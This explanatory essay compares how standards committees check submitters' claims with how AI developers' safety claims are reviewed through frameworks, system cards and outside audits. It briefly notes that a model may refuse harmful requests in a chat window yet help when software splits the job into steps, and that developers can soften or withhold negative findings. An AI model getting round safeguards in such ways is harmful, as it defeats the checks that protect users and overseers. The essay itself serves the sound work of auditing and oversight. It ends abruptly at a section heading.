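# Checking submitters' claims in standards bodies and AI developers' safety claims

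## How a claim reaches a standards committee or an AI safety reviewer

A technical standard is a published agreement on how to make, measure or describe something. It might specify the pitch of a screw thread, the number that stands for each letter inside a computer, or the steps a firm follows to protect its data. Standards committees are groups of experts, most of them unpaid by the standards body, who draft these agreements together and approve them by consensus and ballot. They usually start from a proposal by a submitter (a person, a company or a government body), who also explains what the proposal covers, what evidence supports it and how it came about. The submitter usually knows far more about all this than the committee does.

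AI developers publish similar claims around the release of a model. A safety claim is a statement that the model, or a safeguard or practice, keeps a named risk within a limit. Users, governments and insurers must decide whether to rely on these claims, and they too depend on a description from the party with the most to gain.

### From proposal to published standard

The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, finds that the large standards bodies differ in detail but share the same six broad stages, starting with a proposal and a draft. This section uses two Geneva organisations as its example, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their rulebook is the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, and ISO/IEC (2026) is the first edition to set common procedures for both. ISO's members are national standards organisations, called national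 bodies, and each decides which of ISO's more than 250 technical committees to join. Participating members of a committee must vote and contribute, while observing members receive the documents and may comment.

A company cannot send a proposal to an ISO committee directly. It must first persuade one of the bodies entitled to propose, which are national bodies, committees and their secretariats, certain liaison organisations, and ISO's or IEC's own management. ISO/IEC require the proposer to fill in a form, argue that the market needs the standard, supply a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. Officials then check that the form gives voters enough information, which should take no more than two weeks.

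The committee's members then vote, normally over twelve weeks. The project goes ahead if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to provide experts. A country must give a reason for a no vote to count but needs none for a yes vote, which slightly favours the proposer. The vote is mostly about need, and nobody has yet had to test the proposer's technical account. The AI Standards Hub lists market need, fit with the body's scope and available resources as examples of what this stage establishes.

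Next, a working group writes the draft. Countries appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. Once the group agrees on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies have eight weeks (sixteen at most) to comment. The committee must respond to every comment. Its chair decides when there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The chair may skip the committee draft stage if the working group's experts already agree.

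The enquiry draft then goes to every national body, including those outside the committee, for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. Suppose 24 participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement, but it fails if nobody else votes, because a third of all votes are against. If twelve other countries vote in favour, only 8 of 36 votes, or 22 per cent, are against, and the draft passes. Countries with no expert in the working group can therefore decide a close vote.

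A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised text usually returns as a final draft for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. At that stage nobody may make technical changes, and comments go into a file for the next review. A reviewer who finds a false statement in a final draft must either persuade enough countries to vote down the whole document or let it through and press for a correction or revision afterwards.

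It can take years for a committee to reopen a standard. Each standard has a stability date, until which the committee expects the text to stay unchanged. For a first edition, the date is at most five years away, and each time the committee confirms the standard, it may set a new date up to twelve years ahead. The committee may reopen the text sooner, but someone has to make the case for it.

An outside organisation, such as an industry consortium, can also take a shorter route by applying to a committee for Recognized Submitter status. If two thirds of the participating members who vote agree, the organisation may submit documents it has already published, and these go to the enquiry ballot without a working group or a committee draft. Voters receive the text with an explanatory report, written by the submitter, that covers the key technical concepts.

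### Who pays the reviewers, and what binds them

ISO says its head office accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of its standards work. The organisations that manage projects or lend experts cover the rest, including the experts' travel and time. So the person who reads a draft for errors is usually employed by a firm, university or agency that had its own reasons for sending someone. The duties the rulebook lists for the chair, the secretariat and the project leader concern meetings, drafts, deadlines and replies to comments, but not testing the submitter's evidence. The rules allow time for testing by pausing the project's schedule while laboratories try a method and compare results, but the experts have to ask for the tests.

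Participants also accept a code of conduct. The one-page summary *ISO & IEC Codes of Conduct* includes a duty to declare and manage actual and potential conflicts of interest. ISO's present code replaced three earlier ones in February 2023, according to KAN's *ISO adopts new Code of Ethics and Conduct*. Another rule bars journalists from meetings and bars participants from commenting publicly on the positions others took there, which limits what outsiders can learn.

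IEEE SA, the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, opens its standards meetings to all interested parties. It asks participants to disclose their employer and other affiliations at each meeting, and these are recorded in the minutes. Where ownership might matter, participants also name any parent company, defined as an entity that holds more than half of the voting stock. Committees must watch for signs that one company or interest group dominates the work.

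The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the catalogue of characters that computers can store and exchange, relies more heavily on the submitter. Its *Submitting Successful Character and Script Proposals* advises anyone who wants to add a letter to supply images of it in use, with the letter clearly marked and the source named, and to describe which way the text runs, how the letter sorts and where a line may break. All of this has to be in the document itself, because links could go dead and the proposal becomes part of a permanent archive. A specialist working group sends back comments and the submitter revises. After several rounds, the technical committee, which meets quarterly, may accept the proposal, and an ISO committee then considers it too. The Consortium also recommends finding a champion who attends the committee's meetings, particularly for complex or controversial proposals.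 This is sensible advice, but it means that a proposal's success depends partly on who advocates for it.

Other bodies do not use national votes. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that run the internet, anyone may join a working group's mailing list, and the chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes drafts, invites public comment for a set period and then decides for itself.

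### From a safety framework to a released model

An AI developer's claim takes a shorter path, and the developer handles most of it alone. The path often begins with a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework might, for example, commit the company to protecting a model more strongly against theft once the model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

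Before a release, the developer's staff test the model against the framework. They give it questions and tasks in the dangerous field and try to bypass its safeguards through prompting. Managers then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the protections are sufficient. The company reports the tests and judgements in a system card, a document released with the model that can be hundreds of pages long. Some developers also invite a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the company, to test the model before release, though this step is mostly optional.

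Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most such outside assessment of the companies with the most capable models relies on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether its results are published. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations stand to gain if audits become normal. That is a reason for some caution about the authors' recommendations, but they are well placed to know what the contracts allow.

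The main difference between the two settings comes from who makes the final decision. A proposal that gets too few committee votes does not become a standard, whatever its submitter thinks. An outside evaluator of an AI model can report a problem to the developer, and perhaps to the public if its contract permits, but the developer usually decides whether to release the model. A law or a contract can change this.

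A standards committee's power to refuse a proposal is limited. A company whose proposal fails can still sell the product without the committee's name on it. A flawed proposal can also pass if too few voters notice the flaws.

A published standard may go unchanged for five or twelve years, so an error that gets past review lasts. An AI model, by contrast, keeps changing after release, as do the software around it and the ways people use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail.

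### Who counts as an outside reviewer

Auditors sort reviews by the reviewer's relation to the thing reviewed. In a first-party review, the submitter checks its own work. In a second-party review, someone with a stake as a user or buyer checks it, such as a customer who tests a product before ordering it. In a third-party review, the reviewer is independent of both the submitter and the user or buyer.

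A standards ballot doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The experts mostly come from organisations that will use the standard, sell products based on it or compete with the submitter, so their review is close to second-party review. Some may work for the submitter. A rival's engineer can be a very good checker because the rival has a motive to find flaws, though not flaws that harm none of the organisations taking part.

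In AI, the developer's safety team is a first-party reviewer, however skilled and candid its members are. A bank that tries out a model before offering it to clients is a second party, and it will test what matters to the bank. Third-party review is scarce. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own work, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They rate the best current practice in AI at the lowest of four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit.

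### Five kinds of claim

A careful reader can test some claims at a desk, but others need a laboratory, records or a witness, so who the reviewer is matters more for some than for others. Submitters make five kinds of claim. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | In a standards proposal | In a system card | What the document alone can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: what it covers | "This adds four letters and changes nothing else." | "These tests cover the version on sale." | Much of it for a proposal with its full text attached; very little for a model |
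| Evidence: what the findings show | "These scans show the letter in daily use." | "The results show no dangerous skill." | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence on the page, but not whether that evidence is genuine or complete |
| Performance: how well it works | "The cipher runs fast on cheap chips." | "The filter blocks nearly all harmful requests." | Almost nothing; somebody has to run it |
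| Design history: how it came about | "We picked these constants at random." | "We kept the test questions out of the training data." | Only contradictions within the account |
| Process: what steps people followed | "We consulted the communities that use the script." | "An outside team tested the model before release." | Little without minutes, logs or the word of the people named |

The first row shows an advantage for standards committees: a proposed standard is itself a text, so a reviewer can check the submitter's summary against the clauses. A system card, however, describes a model on the company's servers, and an outsider cannot tell from the card whether that model is the one the staff tested.

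A reviewing body can ask for information that lets reviewers check more from the documents alone. The Unicode Consortium asks submitters for a character's technical properties and, separately, for a description of how the character behaves in writing, so that reviewers can compare the two. A submitter who misunderstands the properties will probably give answers that conflict. This method catches mistakes well but is much less effective against someone who has prepared a consistent false story.

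A false claim may be a lie, an error or an omission, and the reviewer seldom knows which, so checks have to work for all three. Rerunning a test exposes a wrong number whether the submitter invented or miscopied it, and the reviewer does not have to accuse anyone. Similarly, IEEE SA participants lose membership or voting rights whether they fail to disclose an employer or give a materially false answer about their affiliation. That rule does not cover technical statements.

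Omissions are the hardest to catch because there is no statement to check. A fixed list of required contents helps because readers can see which items are missing. Without one, a reader of a system card sees only the tests the developer chose to report. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

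## Checking what a submission says it covers

Every submission comes with the submitter's own account of what it covers, changes or leaves out. Reviewers usually read this account first. It affects which experts see the submission, how long they have and which objections count.

The Unicode Consortium sends each proposal to a specialist group. Separate groups handle emoji, the Chinese characters used across East Asia, and other scripts, so an expert on Arabic writing may never see a symbol submitted as an emoji.

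At IEEE SA, people who have registered an interest in a project are invited to join the group that votes on it. The invitation stays open for at least 15 days, and nobody can join once voting starts. An engineer who stays out because she decides from the scope that the standard doesn't affect her can still send comments if she later finds that it does, but she can't vote. Members also classify themselves by their relation to the scope, for example as producers or users, and no category may hold more than a third of the places. A scope statement that leaves out an affected industry therefore also skews the balance of the vote.

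The first vote lasts at least 30 days, but later rounds can be as short as ten. Before each later round, the committee must point out every substantive change to the text. It doesn't have to point out changes it considers editorial, so whether voters look at a change again can depend on how the committee labels it.

Scope also limits what voters can object to. Once 75 per cent approve a draft, comments must concern text that has changed, text that the changes affect, or objections that remain unresolved. Suppose 100 members vote, 76 approve and 24 object with comments. In the next round, two of the 76 object to a problem they have noticed in an unchanged clause. Approval falls to 74 per cent, which isn't enough, but the group that handles comments may rule the problem out of scope if it explains why to the two voters and to the committee that reviews the result. Their votes may then count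 as objections without comment, which are excluded from the calculation. The draft passes with 74 approvals out of 98 votes, or 75.5 per cent.

### The form for a new character

The form for proposing a character gives reviewers a good deal to check. It appears in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2/WG 2's *Principles and Procedures for Allocation of New Characters and Scripts* (2014), the rules of the ISO working group responsible for ISO/IEC 10646, the ISO counterpart of the Unicode catalogue. Once the group assigns a character a code and name, it cannot change either, even if somebody later proves the name wrong.

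Submitters first state who they are, whether they write for a national body, a liaison organisation or themselves, and whether the proposal is complete. They then state whether they want a new script or an addition to an existing one, and how many characters the proposal contains. They also choose one of eight categories, which range from scripts in daily use to undeciphered signs and doubtful symbols. The category matters because the group reserves the main part of the catalogue for characters in common use and puts rarer ones elsewhere.

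The submitter is then asked whether the character is only a variant form of an existing one, whether a sequence of existing characters could represent it, and whether readers might confuse it with another character. Honest answers to these questions could lead the group to reject the proposal, and any "yes" requires a rationale. The questions closely match the group's own grounds for refusal. A false "no" is fairly easy to catch because the existing catalogue is public and the submitter has to supply a picture of the new character.

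Submitters must also cite sources such as dictionaries, other standards or published texts. Someone who claims that a variant form is a separate character needs detailed printed evidence that writers use the two forms to mark a difference. The group also wants a list of the people the submitter has consulted, preferably with email addresses, so that reviewers can write to them. This is one of the few parts of the form that help reviewers check a claim about process as well as claims about the character.

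The form's weak point is that a submitter can fill in many of the boxes with just a yes or no, or with a promise. The rules include a completed example, dated October 1994, in which Kohji Shibano of Japan requests 448 Braille characters. The entry for published examples of use is "No (will provide)", and suitable names for the characters were also to be provided later. This is probably harmless for Braille, which many people could vouch for, but for an obscure script reviewers would have only the submitter's word until the evidence arrived.

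A proposal can also have effects that its author did not think to declare. Suppose the catalogue contains a capital letter with no small form, and someone proposes to add the small one. The proposal appears to cover only one new character, but it would also change how some software treats the existing capital. Software that ignores the difference between capital and small letters, such as the software that looks up internet domain names, usually converts everything to small letters before comparing. It has left this capital unchanged until now, but after the addition it would convert it, and names stored earlier might no longer match. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2/WG 2 therefore forbids such additions, and anyone who needs the small letter has to propose a new pair of letters. The group can prevent this problem with a rule because it has already worked out the consequences, whereas the reviewer of an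 ordinary proposal has to work them out from scratch.

### The scope paragraph in an IEEE project request

An IEEE submitter declares the scope much earlier, before anyone has written the standard. Work cannot begin without an approved Project Authorization Request (PAR), a short document that sets out the scope, purpose and need, according to IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) PAR Submitter Guidance*. The sample form, IEEE SA's *PAR for a New IEEE Standard* (2022), requires a succinct, factual paragraph on what the standard covers and, if necessary, what it does not. The submitter also names the stakeholders, lists similar standards and explains why the field needs another one.

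Members of the New Standards Committee begin reading the requests about a month before they meet, and comments close 48 hours before the meeting. IEEE SA's *Tips for NesCom Reviewers* (2024) advises them to check that people outside the industry can understand the key terms, that words such as "high" and "low" come with numbers, that the project is assigned to the right committee and that all interested parties are represented. It adds that they are not expected to be experts in every subject and that requiring changes is not their job. They recommend approval, deferral or disapproval, and IEEE SA's Standards Board decides.

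An approved request therefore shows that the scope is clear and that a suitable committee has the project. The scope's accuracy can't be checked yet because there is no draft to compare it with. The balloting group later determines whether the scope in the draft stays within the boundaries of the original request, according to Metanorma's *Recommended Practice for Preparing an IEEE Standards Draft*, a copy of IEEE's drafting template. The group's members can read the whole draft, though many of them will have joined because of the same scope paragraph.

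The character form is better than a paragraph of prose for catching a wrong scope. Its questions are specific, and reviewers can check many of the answers against a picture or a catalogue. Prose is easier to write but harder to test. However, a form with dozens of boxes suits characters because they are all the same sort of thing. Such a form would be hard to design for a body whose standards range from power lines to software.

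### Tracing a change through the text

In an invented example, a standard for phone chargers requires cables and plugs to withstand a certain multiple of the charger's "full load". A manufacturer proposes changes to three clauses and describes them as "Editorial. Aligns wording. No change to requirements."

In clause 3.2, "full load" currently means the highest current the charger can supply. The proposal would change it to mean the charger's rated current, which the manufacturer prints on the label. It would also add a heading for a table of symbols in clause 5.1 and slightly change the wording of clause 8.1, on the label.

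The reviewer first compares the old and new versions of these three clauses. On most chargers, the label matches what the charger can do, so the new definition looks like a neater wording of the old one. A reviewer who trusts the word "editorial" stops here.

A more suspicious reviewer searches the rest of the standard for "full load" and for references to clauses 3.2, 5.1 and 8.1. She finds clauses 6.2, 6.4 and 7.3. She then searches for references to those and finds clause 9.1. Nothing refers to 9.1, so the trace ends with seven clauses.

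Finally she picks a product and works out what each clause requires before and after the change. She chooses a charger that can supply 3 amps but has 2 on its label, because the two definitions differ in that case. If it were also labelled 3 amps, every result would stay the same and the proposal would seem harmless.

| Clause | How she finds it | Effect of the change on this charger |
|---|---|---|
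| 3.2: definition of full load | Submitter's note | Full load falls from 3 amps to 2 |
| 5.1: heading in a table of symbols | Submitter's note | None |
| 8.1: wording of the label | Submitter's note | None |
| 6.2: cable must carry at least 1.5 times full load | Search for "full load" | Minimum falls from 4.5 amps to 3 |
| 6.4: plug must carry at least 1.25 times full load | Search for "full load" | Minimum falls from 3.75 amps to 2.5 |
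| 7.3: test report must state full load | Search for "full load" | Report shows 2 amps instead of 3 |
| 9.1: product summary repeats the figure from 7.3 | Search for "7.3" | Summary shows 2 amps instead of 3 |

The submission changes two required limits, both in clauses the submitter never mentioned. A plug that can safely carry only 2.5 amps would now pass for use with a charger that delivers 3. That is enough to reject the label, whatever the submitter intended.

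The trace also establishes the reviewer's right to object. Rules like IEEE's allow late comments on parts of the draft that a change affects, and she can use the trace to show that clauses 6.2 and 6.4 are affected. Without it, the committee could answer that nobody has proposed to change those clauses.

Her method of searching for "full load" misses a clause that uses "maximum output" instead, as well as other standards that rely on this one. It also takes much longer than reading three clauses, which is a problem when the reviewer is a volunteer.

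### Judging a whole company by one part

An AI developer's claim is harder to trace because outsiders have no complete text to search. Brundage and colleagues call the typical mistake an abstraction error, in which the reviewer examines a part or a simplified version of something and treats the result as if it settled the risk of the whole. The result may still be correct for what was examined.

An auditor may examine a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one, such as an internal research model or a version adapted for a particular customer. The company may also give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after testing, so that the results no longer describe what people use.

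Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but help with them when other software breaks the job into a long chain of steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. A company may also protect its public service well but guard the model itself poorly, and a thief who copies the model can run it without any of the public safeguards.

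The idea has a history in fairness research. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, draws on 2019 work that identified five "abstraction traps" for people who treat fairness as a property of an isolated technical component. It also cites a 2024 survey of 341 AI audits that identified scope as a recurring limitation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, describes researchers who claimed to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model, with figures such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers it detects). Those figures don't measure how well the whole system works in a clinic, where a poor photograph or a rushed doctor can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if the model is good.

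An outsider who doubts the scope a developer claims first has to learn which other models and settings exist, and normally only the developer can provide that list.

### What developers open to outside review

Safety frameworks give some idea of how much a developer intends to let outsiders check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which were taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. A framework gets 0 per cent for a practice it doesn't mention and 100 per cent for one where it meets the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks, two others reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for every score. Overall results ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic),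 with a median of 18 per cent.

External review was one criterion, and the companies that did best on it promised quite different things:

- G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent. It promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework and says it will seek expert advice on its assessments.
- Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a third-party review about once a year.
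- OpenAI scored 50 per cent. Outsiders are to check its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but not its risk assessments or whether it keeps to its framework.
- Cohere scored 25 per cent, mainly for letting outsiders try to break into its systems.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10 per cent because they mention outside expertise or its value but do not firmly commit to an audit.

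Anthropic promised a yearly third-party review of its compliance, but the reviewers were to look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". They could confirm, for example, that staff wrote the required safety report and that the right executive signed it. Their task did not include judging whether the report was correct or whether the safeguards it describes work. A reader who hears only about the yearly review could easily mistake it for a check on safety, which would be an abstraction error.

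The scores also need caution. Stelling and Murray disclose that they worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. That framework got the highest mark for external review. The scores also measure promises, not conduct, so a company could score well and then hire a weak auditor. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored zero on that point.

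### When the developer moves the boundary

Some of these frameworks have changed since. The 75 per cent figure is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and the company explained its reasons at length.

xAI's changes came with less explanation. In February 2025 its framework included a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards by attacking them. By August that had gone, and xAI said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. The February draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version did not. In between, xAI released a model called Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. It did so without a model card (another name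 for a system card), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Outsiders could still compare the model with the draft's thresholds, but they had no report from xAI to help them, and the August version left them no such thresholds for later models.

Google DeepMind rewrote its framework during the same period, and the new version lets the company justify a release partly by how little the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold is also relative, because it applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible. Under such rules, a model can fall outside strict safeguards because of what another company has released. Stelling and colleagues allow that some revisions may reflect genuine learning, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones do without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

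Developers also choose which risks to include. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they leave out others. Cohere does explain, which lets critics dispute its reason. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and also the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on them too immature.

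The law may make this worse. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers more reason to keep their existing promises, but they also give cautious legal departments a reason to keep the next version narrow, since a company that promises less has less to violate.

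### Why reviewers still need a declared scope

Reviewers cannot check everything. A committee that treated every punctuation correction as a possible change to a safety limit would publish very little, and IEEE SA's restriction on late comments stops a few voters from reopening settled text indefinitely. In AI, Brundage and colleagues accept lighter audits when a wrong conclusion would do little harm, because a deeper audit would cost more than it is worth. They also accept audits of a single area, as long as other audits cover the rest.

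In 2024, Stelling and colleagues scored everything the companies had published. They later scored only the frameworks, partly because system cards vary so much in detail and partly because large companies publish more and might gain an unfair advantage. This choice affected the results. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of evidence, gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Readers can understand the difference because both state what they measured.

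A declared scope is therefore a reasonable way to divide up the work, provided that somebody other than the submitter tests the boundary when a mistake would be serious. Submitters can do much of the work for that test. A committee could require anyone who calls a change editorial to attach a list of every clause that uses the altered words. The submitter knows the text and can compile the list fairly quickly, and a reviewer can check it with one or two searches. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2/WG 2 already does something similar when it encourages submitters to name existing characters that look like theirs. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions under which the examined part represents the whole company. A developer could write the first draft of that statement and list the models and settings that the auditor did not see.

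## Deciding whose expert judgement to rely on

A committee member with a list of affected clauses knows where to look, but she may still be unable to judge what she finds. Suppose a committee is revising a standard for rechargeable batteries. An engineer at a battery maker proposes replacing a week-long fire test with a one-hour test that he says catches the same faulty batteries. Another member, who buys equipment for a hospital, has no laboratory and can't follow the engineer's data. The vote closes in twelve weeks, so she can either abstain or rely on someone else's judgement.

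### Why relying on others can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if the buyer has good reasons to believe that the engineer has good reasons for his claim, then she has a good reason to believe it too, even if she could never do the research or understand the results. Her reasons might be that he has studied battery fires for years and has compared the two tests.

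Her reason is unusual because it supports only the view that the engineer knows what he is talking about. His data are evidence that the short test works, but learning that he has them adds nothing to the case for the test. She may also rely on a colleague who relies on the engineer, but Hardwig points out that any such chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. Committees can easily lose sight of this. If the buyer trusts the chair, the chair trusts the working group, and the working group accepted the engineer's summary, all of them are relying on the submitter.

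Hardwig defends this dependence mainly by arguing that someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. People believe far more than they can check. Hardwig admits, for example, that he can't follow the mathematics behind relativity. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he finds absurd.

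Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places went through millions of photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many contributors to such a paper would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig also thinks that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert can't rationally overrule him within his field. She can raise an objection, but only somebody with similar training can tell whether it succeeds. She may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think, for instance, that he has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig says such doubts matter less among specialists, because they can test each other's arguments and will find out who is biased.

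William Bugg, one of the 99 physicists, expected another team to produce a better measurement within three years. A standards committee may not have that protection. The battery committee may have only one specialist in fire tests, and no member has a duty to repeat his work.

The drawback of relying on the engineer is therefore that the committee has to trust his honesty and competence instead of seeing the evidence. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) discusses a later paper in which Hardwig says that an expert must be truthful, competent and conscientious, and that colleagues in other specialities often can't know whether he is. Kappel argues that trust can still produce knowledge, provided that the person who trusts is selective and would stop trusting if warning signs appeared. By that standard, a committee member who would have voted yes whatever the engineer had done doesn't know that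 the short test works, even if it does.

### Four ways to judge the engineer

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. The buyer is worse off than Goldman's layperson because she has heard only one expert. A useful first step is to find another, perhaps at a laboratory that runs the week-long test.

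**Arguments.** Goldman separates statements that only specialists can assess from those outsiders can check. The buyer can't tell whether a battery heated up normally, but she can check whether the report gives the number of batteries tested, names their makers and lists any that passed the short test but failed the long one.

She can also watch the debate. If the engineer answers every problem the second expert raises, while his own points go unanswered, Goldman thinks she has some reason to believe he knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick and smooth answers, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. International committees should take particular care, because a delegate who has attended for fifteen years and is speaking his first language will often sound better informed than a newcomer who is speaking her third.

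Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the holder has mastered their methods and accepts the basic facts of their field. A doctorate makes it more likely that an engineer understands fire tests, but it doesn't show that the engineer ran a particular test properly or reported every result.

Goldman says that if a layperson has good evidence that one expert is biased and none that the other is, they should prefer the second, other things being equal. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 5 per cent of the studies paid for by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those paid for by non-profit organisations. That gap is a good reason to trust a favourable result less when the company paid for it, though it doesn't prove that the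 company studies were wrong, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well.

Nearly everyone on a committee has an employer with an interest in the outcome. A shorter test would save the engineer's firm money but reduce the laboratory's business. What either says against its own interest therefore deserves more weight than what it says in support of that interest. The buyer will find it harder to notice an interest that a whole field shares. If every battery maker wants the shorter test, all their engineers may sincerely agree that it works.

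Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to rely on them. He argues that a layperson who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people can work out in advance whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge.

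It would help the buyer to know that the engineer once correctly warned that a particular battery design would overheat. His present claim will be harder to check, because if the short test misses some faults, the result may be a few more fires several years from now, each with several possible causes. She couldn't infer much about this claim from a good record on routine matters, such as the dimensions of a plug.

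Goldman admits that laypeople can only occasionally find out an expert's track record, and that a juror has no chance to look for it. A standards committee can check track records more easily than a jury because it keeps documents and often works with the same people for years. It could record what submitters predicted and, at each review of the standard, note what happened.

### What agreement among experts is worth

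The buyer could also count how many experts agree with the engineer. American courts did something like this from 1923 to 1993, when they admitted scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in the field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several factors. Counting can work well or be useless depending on the conditions, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the buyer initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and then a checker endorses it. Checkers of this kind endorse 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, such a checker would endorse 90 true claims and 30 false ones. So 90 of the 120 endorsed claims are true, and one endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to 75 per cent.

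The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, which here is 90/30, or 3. The buyer multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3 and gets 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If five checkers reach their views independently, she multiplies by 3 five times and gets 243 to 1, or about 99.6 per cent.

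Suppose that only the first checker looked at the claim and the other four repeat his view. They would have repeated it whether the claim was true or false, so each of their endorsements has a likelihood ratio of 1. After all five endorsements, the probability that the claim is true is still 75 per cent.

Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, and however reliable the guru is, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman's general condition is that a second expert's endorsement adds weight only if:

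P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) > P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

P stands for probability, and the vertical line means "given that". If the two sides are equal, Goldman calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first. For example, if a colleague supports the engineer 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the engineer is right, his support adds no evidence. The buyer therefore can't conclude that two people are independent just because they sometimes disagree.

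Most real cases fall in between. In the table, some endorsers each have a 50 per cent chance of checking the claim themselves, and otherwise repeat the first checker's verdict. An objector is an equally reliable checker who worked independently. Such checkers object to 10 per cent of true claims and 70 per cent of false ones, so an objection divides the odds that the claim is true by 7.

| What the buyer hears | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
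|---|---|---|
| One endorsement | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Five independent endorsements | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Five endorsements, four of them repeats | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Five endorsements, four from people who check half the time | 13.7 to 1 | 93% |
| Five independent endorsements and one objection | 34.7 to 1 | 97% |
| Five endorsements, four of them repeats, and one objection | 3 to 7 | 30% |

The last two rows both describe five experts against one, but the claim is very probably true in one case and more likely to be false in the other. Goldman also concludes, in general terms, that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other.

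Strict checking can also make up for having few checkers. A checker who endorses 90 per cent of true claims but only 3 per cent of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 30, so a single endorsement raises the buyer's confidence in a claim from 50 to 97 per cent. Three independent ordinary checkers have a combined ratio of 27.

No committee knows these percentages for its own members, but the buyer can still ask each endorser what he did. Goldman describes two answers that would give an endorsement weight: the expert reached his view separately, for example by running his own experiment, or he started from the engineer's reasons, looked for objections the engineer hadn't considered, and found that they failed. "I read his report and it seemed fine" is much weaker support.

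The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a layperson may assume that experts are independent. Goldman disagrees because people in one field often learn from the same person or group. In standards work, assuming independence is especially risky when one organisation has much more expertise than the others, as when NIST relied on the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking agency, for advice on cryptography.

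### Whether laypeople can do this well enough

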